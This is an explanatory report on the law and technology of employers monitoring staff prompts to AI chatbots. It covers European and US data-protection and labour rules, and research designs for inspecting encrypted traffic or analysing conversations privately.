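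The law sets no fixed period for keeping records. CNIL recommends six months to a year for logs and expects employers to justify anything longer. An employer that left Anthropic's six-year default for agent transcripts unchanged would have trouble meeting that standard. Under the ICO's guidance, employers must not keep data just because it might be useful later, which rules out the most common reason for archiving everything.

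Local law can be stricter than CNIL's figures. In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the Lombardy regional government €50,000 over its records of employees' email and internet use. The region had kept email metadata for 90 days and web browsing logs for twelve months without first reaching the agreement with employee representatives that Italian labour law requires. Among recent fines, this is probably the closest to a case about an employer's log of visits to AI sites, and it did not depend on anyone reading a message.

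Employees can usually ask for a copy of the data that monitoring has produced about them. An employer that stores full prompts may then have to search thousands of chats and remove other people's details before handing the chats over. An employer that records only rule matches has far less to search.

### Works councils in Germany

German employees can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, the council has a right of co-determination over technical systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This means the employer cannot introduce such a system without the council's agreement, and if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed" to mean "capable of", so the right applies even if the employer doesn't intend to monitor anyone.

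An intercepting proxy that logs users, a browser control that reports pastes and a compliance API that delivers chats fit this description. An employer would normally negotiate a works agreement that sets out which data it collects, who may read the data and whether the employer can use the data to discipline employees. Such an agreement cannot lower the GDPR's standard, as the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in December 2024.

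The Hamburg Labour Court issued the first known German ruling on ChatGPT and works councils on 16 January 2024. According to Littler's *Germany*, written by lawyers who obtained the decision, the employer published guidelines allowing staff to use AI tools through a web browser. Staff who wanted to use ChatGPT had to open private accounts at their own expense. The group works council, which represents employees across a group of companies, argued that the employer had ignored its rights.

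The court rejected the claim partly because the employer had not installed ChatGPT on company devices and employees used their own accounts, according to Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024). OpenAI might record what they did, but the employer had no access to those records. The browser also kept a record of use, but the company already had an agreement with the council about browsers. The employer's rules on using AI fell outside co-determination because they concerned how people did their work, not their conduct in the workplace.

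SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, stresses that the way this company had introduced the tools was decisive. A company workspace would give the employer access to the records it lacked in the Hamburg case, so the works council would very probably have a say. Private accounts therefore avoid negotiations with the council, but they put company data into accounts that the employer cannot inspect. The judgment came from a court of first instance and dealt with the works council's rights, not with whether the arrangement protected customers' data.

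German courts have also excluded evidence that employers obtained unlawfully. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court ruled that an employer could not use recordings from a keylogger, a program that records every keystroke, to justify dismissing a developer for doing private work, because it had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious misconduct when it installed the program. The same objection could apply to a device agent that records everything typed into a chatbot.

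### The United Kingdom

The ICO issued its guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The guidance is still in use but under review, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed parts of UK data protection law. The ICO's advice to choose the least intrusive means will probably not change fundamentally, according to Employment Law Worldview's *UK government issues consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026).

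The ICO's *Employment practices and data protection* explains that "must" refers to a legal requirement, "should" to what the ICO expects employers to do unless they have a good reason not to, and "could" to a suggestion. Under the ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*, an employer must carry out an impact assessment before monitoring emails and messages, and should carry one out for data loss prevention tools. Software that scans prompts for leaks arguably falls into both categories, so an employer would be unwise to rely on the "should".

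The ICO also considers it difficult to justify reading emails and messages if network traffic data would serve the purpose. If that data isn't enough, the employer can use it to narrow down whose messages to read. For prompts, the employer would first check which laptops connect to unapproved AI services, then look more closely only at those. A ban on private use doesn't by itself justify opening private messages, particularly if managers have tolerated such use.

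The ICO allows covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct. Senior management should authorise it, and it should have a narrow target and a short time limit. Secretly capturing everyone's prompts to find out who uses ChatGPT would be very unlikely to qualify.

UK law also regulates the interception of communications. Regulations from 2018 let a business intercept communications on its own systems for purposes such as detecting unauthorised use, if it makes reasonable efforts to tell users this may happen.

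The UK government is considering stronger rules. Its consultation *Make Work Pay* (2026), which ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026, asked whether to introduce a statutory code of practice, a legal duty to consult unions or elected representatives, or non-statutory guidance. The paper cites a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, compared with one in five employers in separate ICO research from 2023. It adds that estimates range from 20% to 85%, probably because researchers define monitoring differently.

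### Does the EU AI Act cover leak detectors?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places strict duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under point 4(b) of Annex III, these include systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or make decisions affecting promotion, dismissal or other terms of work.

These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). From that date, an employer that uses a high-risk system will have to assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

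Whether a leak detector counts as high-risk under the Act depends first on whether it is an AI system, and then on whether its maker intends it to evaluate people. A trained classifier is probably an AI system, but a program that only searches for card-number patterns may not be. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May 2026, is meant to clarify such cases but is not final.

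The European Commission's most relevant example is an AI system that a courier company uses to find labelling mistakes and parcels that go off their route. It alerts only the employee in charge, who corrects the problem. The Commission regards any monitoring of workers here as incidental to keeping deliveries running smoothly, so the system falls outside point 4(b). A detector that warns the sales manager, and nobody else, about a customer list looks similar.

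A product that scores each employee's risk from their prompts and sends the score to managers or the personnel department is much closer to evaluating behaviour. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the Commission's examples under point 4(b) focus on tools that, among other things, monitor behaviour or affect dismissal. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow tasks, but not those that profile people. Under the interpretation in Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, the draft rules out this exemption for behavioural scoring.

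Ordinary DLP products fall between these two cases. They log the names of people who break a rule, and an administrator may look at who does so most often. An employer could reasonably argue that the product protects data rather than evaluates staff, but the argument weakens each time the employer uses the log in a disciplinary case. Data protection law applies either way, so the postponement does not give employers permission to monitor staff in the meantime.

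### Federal law in the United States

The US federal Wiretap Act, which Congress extended to electronic communications in 1986, prohibits intentionally intercepting their contents, with broad exceptions. An intercepting proxy captures the contents of the manager's prompt, so using one violates the Act unless an exception applies.

The consent exception is the most useful to employers. Under federal law, one party's consent is enough, and the manager is a party to the conversation with the chatbot. Courts often infer consent when an employer has clearly announced monitoring and the employee keeps using the system. They infer it only for the monitoring that was announced, so a policy about email may not cover prompts to a private ChatGPT account. Consent that European regulators consider too weak can therefore be enough in the United States.

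The provider exception lets the provider of a communications service intercept messages in the normal course of business when this is necessary to run the service or protect the provider's rights or property. An employer that runs its own network can argue that it qualifies as a provider and that stopping leaks protects its property. This is a weaker legal basis than consent, because the exception doesn't cover monitoring for other purposes.

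Some states have stricter laws. California's wiretap law generally requires the consent of all parties, and it is uncertain how courts would apply that requirement to a conversation between an employee and an AI provider.

The Stored Communications Act prohibits unauthorised access to stored communications, but exempts access that the service's provider has authorised. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), a federal appeals court applied this exemption to an insurance company that had searched an agent's email on the company's own system. With a ChatGPT or Claude workspace, the AI company stores the chats and authorises the employer's access through the contract and the compliance API. The employer's access is probably lawful under the Act, although courts have had little opportunity to test this.

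The law treats private accounts differently. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), the owner of a fitness business read a former employee's Hotmail messages using a password saved on a company computer. A federal court in New York held that this broke the Stored Communications Act, even though the business had a policy reserving the right to inspect its computers. An employer that opened the sales manager's private ChatGPT history because the laptop was still signed in would take a similar risk.

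Browser controls are harder to classify because they read the text before it leaves the laptop. They don't access the provider's storage, and courts have disagreed about whether capturing keystrokes on a device counts as intercepting a communication. Employers can largely avoid the question by giving clear notice and getting consent.

### State notice laws and California

New York, Connecticut and Delaware require private employers to tell employees about electronic monitoring.

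| State | Notice the employer must give | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Written notice on hiring, which the employee acknowledges, and a posted notice | $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second, $3,000 for each later one |
| Connecticut | Prior written notice and a posted notice | Same amounts as New York |
| Delaware | Electronic notice each day the employee uses the employer's email or internet, or a single notice that the employee acknowledges | $100 per violation |

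These laws require notice but do not limit what the employer may read, and the penalties are small. New York exempts processes that manage the volume of email or internet use, don't target individuals and serve only to maintain or protect the computer system. That exemption covers a spam filter but probably not a tool that records what each employee pasted. Connecticut lets an employer skip the notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect certain misconduct and expects monitoring to produce evidence.

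California comes closest to the European approach. Since January 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employees of for-profit businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds. These employers must tell staff what personal information they collect and why, and employees can ask to see, correct or delete it, subject to exceptions. Collection must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 require risk assessments for some kinds of processing, including certain automated profiling of employees through systematic observation. A tool that scores employees on their prompts could fall under that rule more easily than one that only blocks card numbers.

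In September 2025 the state's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for failing to give job applicants proper notice of their privacy rights. The case showed that the agency enforces the Act for workers as well as shoppers, although it didn't involve monitoring.

### Talk about pay and working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees in the United States when they act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer may not spy on such activity or give the impression that it does. The Act does not protect supervisors, so it might cover the developer but not a sales manager who runs a team.

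A private question to a chatbot about overtime may not count as acting together, but a group of developers drafting a letter about their hours in a shared workspace probably would. An employer that searched the logs for words such as "union" or "strike" would take a serious legal risk, while a DLP rule for card numbers would create little risk.

In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, proposed in a memo that intrusive electronic monitoring be presumed unlawful if it would tend to discourage protected activity. The acting general counsel withdrew the memo in February 2025. The memo was never binding, and the older ban on surveillance remains in place.

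European data protection rules give similar protection. The GDPR treats union membership as a special category of personal data, and the ICO lists emails to union representatives among the communications an employer might choose not to monitor.

### The duty to prevent leaks

An employer that does no monitoring could also break the law. The GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data with appropriate security. If a sales manager pastes a customer list into a private AI account, the customers' data goes to a company with which the employer has no data processing contract. The employer may have to report this to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and would struggle to assess the incident without a record of it.

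American laws for particular industries are more specific. The Safeguards Rule requires mortgage brokers and many other non-bank financial firms to monitor and log authorised users' activity and detect when those users misuse customer information. Hospitals covered by the health privacy law HIPAA must have ways to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient records. They also need a specific contract with any company that handles those records on their behalf, which an employee's personal chatbot account does not provide.

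Trade secret law also gives employers a reason to monitor AI use. In both the EU and the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. If a company knew its engineers were pasting source code into private accounts and did nothing, a rival could argue that the code was no longer protected.

In October 2025 the ICO fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million for weak security after a 2023 attack in which criminals stole the data of 6.6 million people. Capita's systems raised an alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the affected device. The case shows that collecting alerts is not enough if nobody acts on them, but because the attackers were outsiders, it does not show that an employer must read its staff's prompts.

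The two sets of duties conflict less than they appear to, because security law mostly requires a result and lets employers choose the tools. An employer can approve a workspace, block other services, train staff and warn them before they send sensitive data, without permanently storing what they write. The conflict is sharper in finance, where some firms must keep certain business communications and so may have to store chats that a shop or a software company would struggle to justify keeping.

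### Recent decisions on monitoring and chats

Recent European penalties have mostly concerned older kinds of monitoring. In December 2024 CNIL fined a property company €40,000 for software that counted three to fifteen minutes without keyboard or mouse activity as idle time and took regular screenshots of employees' computers. The company also filmed its staff continuously, with sound, and had not done an impact assessment. Software that records the screen to find out who uses AI would raise much the same objections, because it collects far more than that purpose requires.

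In 2025 the Italian authority fined the motorway operator Autostrade per l'Italia €420,000 for using an employee's Facebook posts and private Messenger and WhatsApp conversations in disciplinary proceedings. Colleagues and another person had sent the company screenshots. The authority held that being able to obtain private messages did not entitle the company to use them. An employer that came across a private AI chat while investigating a leak could face the same objection if it used the chat to discipline someone over something else.

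No court or regulator appears to have ruled on an employer that read its employees' AI chats. The Hamburg case concerned a works council's rights, and the employer there could not see the chats. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled, in *United States v. Heppner*, that attorney-client privilege did not protect a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude. That dispute was with prosecutors rather than an employer, but an employee's chats with a chatbot to prepare a complaint against the company may also lack the protection of a conversation with a lawyer.

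## Ways to check traffic while reading less of it

An employer can check for leaks without reading and keeping everything its staff type. Some employers already limit what their tools decrypt, store or show to administrators, and researchers have designed systems that would limit this further. Each of these limits also hides information from the employer, sometimes including the leak itself.

### Measures already in use

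The simplest measure is to exempt certain websites from decryption. European regulators recommend this for banks and health services, and an employer can add trade union sites to the same list. The proxy passes this traffic through without decrypting it, so the employer can't read a message to a union representative, but it also can't see a customer list uploaded to an exempt site. The log may still show that a particular laptop connected to the union's server, because the site's name is usually visible without decryption. To keep union membership private, the employer also has to leave those entries out of the log.

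Exemptions don't work well for chatbots because they answer questions about tax, illness and source code at the same address. A proxy that decrypts chatgpt.com to look for customer lists also decrypts a sales manager's question about a medical symptom.

Software that looks for sensitive data has to examine the text of prompts, but it can do so on the employee's laptop and keep only the verdict. It might record that it blocked a ChatGPT prompt containing customer data at 2:03, then discard the text. Neither the employer nor the software's vendor receives a copy. However, nobody can check the verdict against the text afterwards, which matters because most alerts may be false when sensitive prompts are rare. Keeping only verdicts therefore works better for warnings and blocking, where the employee can see the text and spot a mistake, than for disciplinary cases.

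An event log without text records that someone pasted 40 kilobytes into a website, but not whether the text was sensitive. It protects the content and still reveals unusual behaviour, such as a hundred large pastes in the week before a resignation. If the log includes a hash of the pasted text, the hash doesn't hide a short item such as a phone number, because anyone who sees the log can hash every possible phone number and look for a match.

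Employers can also hide names from the administrator who reviews alerts. The administrator sees a code and has to ask a second person, such as the data protection officer, to approve revealing the name. Microsoft's Insider Risk Management, which looks for risky behaviour by staff, replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default. Hiding names makes it harder for an administrator to single out a colleague, but it delays the response to a real leak. It also fails when the text identifies the person, as when a manager asks a chatbot to improve an email that ends with the manager's name.

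Keeping records for only a short time limits what a thief or a future manager can find, but the records may be gone by the time a leak is discovered. An employer can reduce this problem by deleting text within days and keeping metadata longer.

All these measures depend on settings that the employer can change, so employees have to trust the employer to keep them in place. Much of the published research is on ways to replace some of that trust with cryptography.

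### Handing over keys for chosen connections

Wilkens, Amann and colleagues propose leaving the browser's connection to the website intact and giving the employer the decryption keys for some connections (*Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring*, 2021).

The browser connects directly to the website, checks the real certificate and agrees on keys as usual. A small program on the laptop collects the keys, which Firefox and Chrome can write to a file, and checks a list to decide whether to share them. To share them, it sends them to the company's monitoring system with a random number that identifies the connection, taken from the browser's first message (the ClientHello). The monitoring system receives a copy of all the encrypted traffic and decrypts the connections for which it has keys. For the rest, it has only metadata.

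This avoids the certificate faults that researchers found in interception products, and it needs nothing from the AI provider. Any detector can examine the decrypted text, including one that judges free text. The employer has to trust the laptop to hand over the right keys, so the researchers suggest signing the list on another machine to stop an attacker from changing it.

The monitoring system also gains more power than it needs, because in TLS 1.3 the key that decrypts a message can be used to forge one. Only some older TLS 1.2 methods use a separate key to detect changes, and the laptop could withhold that key. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot describe TLS-RaR, a proposal for household devices that releases the keys only after the communication has ended.

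Wilkens and colleagues tested their design by loading the 1,000 most popular websites. The monitoring system took about 2.5 times as long to process encrypted traffic as to process the same traffic in plain text. Because the keys arrived slightly late, the system could fully decrypt only 1.3% of connections when it processed its copy of the traffic immediately. It still read 98.9% of the data, since it usually missed just the first packets. When it delayed the copy by 40 milliseconds, it could decrypt 99.99% of connections. Users don't notice this delay because the original traffic isn't held back. For the same reason, the system can record the customer list being sent to ChatGPT but can't stop it.

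The prototype forwarded every key, so the researchers did not test the selection. It supported one encryption method and could not handle QUIC or resumed connections, which are common on the web. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot add that few programs export their keys, because malware could exploit the same feature. The employer would still be unable to read traffic from a coding agent that doesn't export them. The selection also applies to whole connections, so if chatgpt.com is on the list, the employer can read the medical question as well as the customer list.

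For future work, Wilkens and colleagues suggest sending the keys to a third party, such as a trade union, while the company stores only encrypted traffic. Nobody would read the traffic unless there was an incident, and then the third party would release the keys to the connections under investigation. The company could not read the traffic without those keys, so encryption would enforce the requirement for a second person's approval.

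The third party would have to collect the keys as people work. *CUSTOS* (2026), a paper on preserving evidence in company networks, explains that decrypting recorded TLS 1.3 connections with forward secrecy takes secrets that someone exported during the connection or recovered from a device's memory. The union would therefore hold the keys to everything the company had recorded, and would become a target.

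### Giving the middlebox limited rights

*Multi-Context TLS (mcTLS)* (Naylor, Schomp and colleagues, 2015) describes a version of TLS in which both ends know about the middlebox and decide what it may do, instead of giving it full access.

In mcTLS, the browser and server divide the traffic into sections, called contexts, each with its own keys. The suggested contexts for web traffic are the request headers, request body, response headers and response body. A middlebox can be allowed to read a context, to read and change it, or to do neither. The browser and server each create half of every context key, and the middlebox needs both halves. A bank's server could therefore stop middleboxes from reading its customers' traffic by withholding its half.

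An employer looking for leaks could get read-only access to request bodies, which contain the prompts, and no access to request headers, which contain the sign-in cookies. An intruder in the middlebox could then read prompts but couldn't use those cookies to take over accounts. The middlebox would receive prompts as plain text, so it could assess free text as well as search for patterns. It would also receive the medical question, because mcTLS can't separate prompts by subject unless the chatbot's own software puts them in different contexts.

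The performance overhead was modest. Servers could set up 23% to 35% fewer connections a second than with ordinary interception, while the middlebox could handle 45% to 75% more. Web browsing required less than 2% more data after the initial exchange. Servers can avoid most of their extra work by letting the browser distribute the keys, but then the protocol no longer ensures that the server has agreed to the middlebox's access.

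The design assumes that both ends follow the protocol and don't secretly share keys with others. Other researchers later found two flaws in it, according to de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot. An attacker could make the middlebox apply the rules for the wrong website, but only by controlling the network on both sides of it, which few attackers could do. A middlebox with read-only rights could also change content and mislead other read-only middleboxes, although the browser or server would reject the change.

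*And Then There Were More* (2017), by some of the researchers who designed mcTLS, presents Middlebox TLS (mbTLS). Each end sets up a separate connection to its own middleboxes. The middlebox's software runs in an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner, and the processor can prove to others which program is running there. An employee's browser could therefore check that the middlebox was running an approved leak detector rather than a program that stored every prompt. mbTLS is also meant to work with software that supports only ordinary TLS, so the AI provider might not have to change anything.

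The employee then has to trust the processor's maker and the program. Attackers have repeatedly broken the protection of such enclaves, so some later researchers avoided them. The middleboxes need special hardware, and the extra connections slow the setup.

Middlebox-aware TLS (maTLS), published in 2019, lets the browser check the connection beyond the proxy, which it normally can't do. Each stretch of the route has its own TLS connection, but the browser can check the identity of every middlebox and of the real server, as well as the encryption on each stretch. The middleboxes also add a record to each message showing which of them changed it. The browser could therefore refuse a proxy that used obsolete encryption, a fault that tests of interception products have often found. maTLS would not stop the proxy from reading the text, and the browser gets only some of these protections if the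 website doesn't support maTLS.

The design requires each middlebox to have a certificate from a public authority, and the certificates issued are listed in a public log. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot point out that small companies could not get certificates for their own equipment if authorities checked applicants strictly, but an attacker could get one under a convincing name if they did not.

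### Searching traffic without decrypting it

A middlebox can also look for certain words without being able to read the rest. Sherry, Lan and colleagues (2015) built BlindBox, which does this.

Suppose a company marks its confidential designs with the phrase "Project Heron". When an employee sends a prompt, the software on the laptop encrypts it with TLS as usual. It also cuts the text into short pieces, encrypts them with a second key, and sends them alongside the normal traffic. The middlebox has a copy of "Project Heron" encrypted with that second key, but not the key itself, and checks for matching pieces. The comparison reveals whether and where the phrase occurs, but practically nothing about the rest of the prompt.

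This works for fixed strings. It covered all the rules in a public set for finding document watermarks, which resembles a search for confidentiality markings. It can't recognise a summary that describes the design in different words, and it can't search for every possible card number. In a second mode, the middlebox can decrypt the whole connection, but only after a fixed string matches. The employer could then run any detector it liked on the decrypted text.

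The provider has to take part, because its server must confirm that the encrypted pieces match the real prompt. Otherwise, faulty or dishonest software on the laptop could send harmless pieces with a sensitive prompt. The design also assumes that an organisation the employee trusts writes the search rules. Sherry and colleagues warn against using BlindBox where one party controls both the rules and the middlebox, since that party could search for any sensitive term. An employer that wrote its own rules would control both, and could search for words such as "strike".

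The middlebox processed 166 megabits a second, compared with 85 for Snort, a standard tool that reads plain text. But connections were slow to set up, because the middlebox has to obtain its encrypted rules again for each one. Setup took 0.65 seconds for ten keywords, 1.6 seconds for 100, and 97 seconds for a typical set of 3,000 rules for detecting attacks. The delay for a short list of project names would probably be bearable. The amount of data for a typical web page rose by a factor of 2.5, or four with the more thorough way of cutting up the text. Prompts are usually short, so the setup time would matter more to chatbot users than the extra data.

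Later work has reduced the setup overhead, and *PrivBox* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to prepare the rules. *Patterns and Interactions in Network Security* (2019) still lists complexity as a weakness of both BlindBox and mbTLS. It also explains that no one used fully homomorphic encryption instead, though it could in principle run any check on encrypted data, because it was orders of magnitude too slow.

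### Proving that a prompt follows the rules

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. Grubbs, Arun and colleagues used such proofs in *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (2022) to let a laptop show that its encrypted traffic obeys a company rule.

When a laptop joins the network, the company gives it the rule, such as a ban on social security numbers in messages. The laptop encrypts the prompt normally, then computes a proof that the text inside the encrypted message follows the rule. The middlebox receives both and forwards the message only if the proof is valid. The proof reveals only that the text follows the rule.

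TLS 1.3 complicates this because its encryption doesn't tie an encrypted message to a single text, so a laptop could be altered to send one text and produce a proof about another. Grubbs and colleagues found that the encrypted message and the messages that set up the connection together determine a single text. The laptop therefore also proves that it used the key from that setup.

Employees don't have to trust the middlebox with their prompts, as long as the cryptography is secure and the middlebox doesn't collude with the server. The laptops and middlebox need new software, but the provider doesn't need to change anything and can't tell that the company uses the system. The rules are normally public, which gives employees clear notice, although a company may not want to distribute a list of its secret project names. The system isn't designed to stop people who deliberately hide their traffic.

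In 2022, a laptop took about 14 seconds to compute the first proof on a connection and three to eight seconds for each later one, while the middlebox checked a proof in two to five milliseconds. The laptop also had to store hundreds of megabytes. This was close to usable for checking which websites someone looks up, but not for most other traffic.

In *Zombie* (2024), Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues made the method faster and extended it to data loss prevention. They tested it with five of Microsoft's patterns, including those for taxpayer and passport numbers. Proving that 1,000 bytes contained none of these patterns took 1.7 seconds, down from an estimated 19. They put the overall delay at one to two milliseconds per byte, so a 50-kilobyte customer list would take between 50 and 100 seconds. The middlebox could check at most 380 small packets a second, which is too slow for a busy office.

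The laptop can avoid the wait by sending the traffic immediately and the proof shortly afterwards. That may be acceptable for blocking websites, but the AI provider would already have a leaked customer list by the time the employer noticed the proof was missing.

Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle cover any calculation, including a classifier that judges free text. But larger calculations take more computing to prove, and Zhang and colleagues found even pattern matching uncomfortably slow. Their system also checks each packet separately, while a language model would need the whole prompt.

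### Why companies have not adopted these designs

De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot compared the proposals that existed in 2020 with 19 reasons for wanting to read encrypted traffic. They found no reason that gave both the user's side and the website a strong incentive to cooperate. For example, an employer wants to prevent leaks, but the website it connects to gains little from helping. A protocol that requires changes at both ends is therefore unlikely to spread.

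Changes to TLS are also slow, even when most of the industry wants them. Zhang and colleagues note that the move from TLS 1.2 to 1.3 took ten years of design, and that only about 60% of secure web servers supported TLS 1.3 five years after its release. Ordinary interception, by contrast, needs only a root certificate on the company's own laptops.

AI providers have a stronger incentive than most websites to support such checks, because they sell workspaces to the employers who want them. But they have already built compliance interfaces, account restrictions and, at Anthropic, inference hooks. These features are an easier way to satisfy customers than rebuilding TLS, and they expose the full text to the employer. Providers have little reason to help employers check personal accounts.

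| Design | Does the AI provider have to cooperate? | Can it judge free text? | Whom or what the employee must trust | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective decryption | No | Yes | The list of sites and the monitoring system | 2.5 times the processing of plain text |
| mcTLS | Yes | Yes, in the parts it may read | The middlebox, within its permissions | 23–35% fewer new connections per second at the server |
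| mbTLS | Possibly not | Yes | The processor and the approved program | Slower connection setup |
| maTLS | For full protection | Yes | The middlebox, whose identity the browser can check | Slower connection setup |
| BlindBox | Yes | No, unless a fixed string matches first | Whoever writes the rules | 0.65 to 97 seconds of setup |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | No | Not at a practical speed | The cryptography | 1–2 milliseconds per byte for data patterns |

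### The dispute over Enterprise Transport Security

Some companies wanted to keep traffic readable by changing how TLS 1.3 creates its keys. While the standard was being drafted, industry participants asked for ways to inspect traffic, and security and privacy advocates pointed to the weaknesses that middleboxes had introduced. Despite the industry requests, the final version no longer let anyone use a long-term key to decrypt recorded traffic. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) then published a variant, Enterprise Transport Security (ETS), which the Bank Policy Institute, an American banking group, had promoted.

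ETS differs from TLS 1.3 in the key exchange. In simplified form, the browser picks a secret number *c* and sends *g^c*, while the server picks a secret *s* and sends *g^s*, where *g* is a public number and the arithmetic makes it infeasible to work back to *c* or *s*. Each side can compute the shared secret, *g^(cs)*, but an observer can't. In TLS 1.3, both sides normally choose new numbers for each connection. Under ETS, the server keeps using the same *s* and gives a copy to the monitoring system, which captures *g^c* from the network and raises it to the power *s* to get the shared secret.

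Critics object that this removes forward secrecy. Anyone who steals *s* can decrypt all the recorded connections that used it, and *s* is easier to steal when more machines hold a copy. For this reason, ETS was given an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, CVE-2019-9191. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged people not to use ETS, and a draft from the American Civil Liberties Union proposed that browsers reject servers that used it. ETSI asked NIST to delay its guidelines on configuring TLS so that they could include the new standard, but NIST declined.

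De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot consider part of this criticism misdirected. In the situations that the standard describes, outside users connect with ordinary TLS to a firewall at the edge of the company's network, and ETS protects only the stretch inside. Users can't tell that ETS is in use, but they also couldn't tell if the company sent their data over that stretch unencrypted. The criticism still applies inside the network, where a single stolen key would expose a large archive of traffic.

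Wilkens and colleagues instead attribute ETS to pressure from legislators who wanted access for law enforcement. The banks' role is the better-supported explanation, since the standard's title refers to access control in enterprise networks and data centres.

ETS would do little for an employer that wants to check prompts. The employer doesn't run OpenAI's servers, so it can't make them reuse a key or share it. Its firewall would still have to intercept the connection to read the sales manager's prompt, and ETS would only help other machines inside the company decrypt the intercepted traffic.

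Another proposal, a TLS extension called tls_visibility, would have let the server encrypt the session's secrets for an approved monitoring system if the browser agreed. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot note that a malicious user could refuse. That matters less for accidental leaks, but the extension also needs the server's help, so it has the same problem with outside AI services.

### Patterns across many conversations

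An employer that only wants to know what its staff use AI for may not need to examine individual prompts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a method Anthropic developed for such questions and its use on a million conversations from Claude's consumer service.

Claude first summarises each conversation and notes features such as its topic and language. It is instructed to leave out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries by converting them into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. Claude names and describes each group, and arranges the groups into broader categories. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst sees a heading such as "help with spreadsheet formulas" and its share of the total, but not the conversations themselves.

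In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Anthropic also used Claude to look for private information at each stage and found very little in the finished groups. This is encouraging but doesn't guarantee privacy, because a language model did most of both removing the private information and checking for it.

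Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. OpenAI's researchers took a similar approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), in which software classified the messages and no researcher read them. Google researchers provided the missing privacy guarantee in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which groups conversations under differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that the results hardly depend on any one conversation.

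A company could use such a summary to discover that its sales staff often ask chatbots to sort customer lists, and then buy them an approved tool. This would work best in a large firm, because in an office of forty people few topics would have enough users to meet the minimum group size. Whoever runs the analysis also needs access to the full conversations, so running it on a compliance API does little to protect staff privacy unless the employer keeps the text away from administrators.

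A summary of this kind can't reveal a single leak. The sales manager's customer list would disappear into a group about spreadsheets, without a name or a time, and an unusual leak would fall into a group too small to appear. Differential privacy makes this limit exact. If *D* is a set of conversations and *D′* is the same set without one of them, a differentially private method *M* must satisfy

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ *e^ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*] + *δ*

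for every possible set of results *S*. Here *ε* sets the strength of the protection and *δ* is a tiny allowance for failure. A leak detector has to do the reverse and give a different result when one bad conversation is present. With *ε* = 1 and *δ* close to zero, an alarm that sounds 1% of the time when there is no leak could sound at most about 2.7% of the time when there is one.
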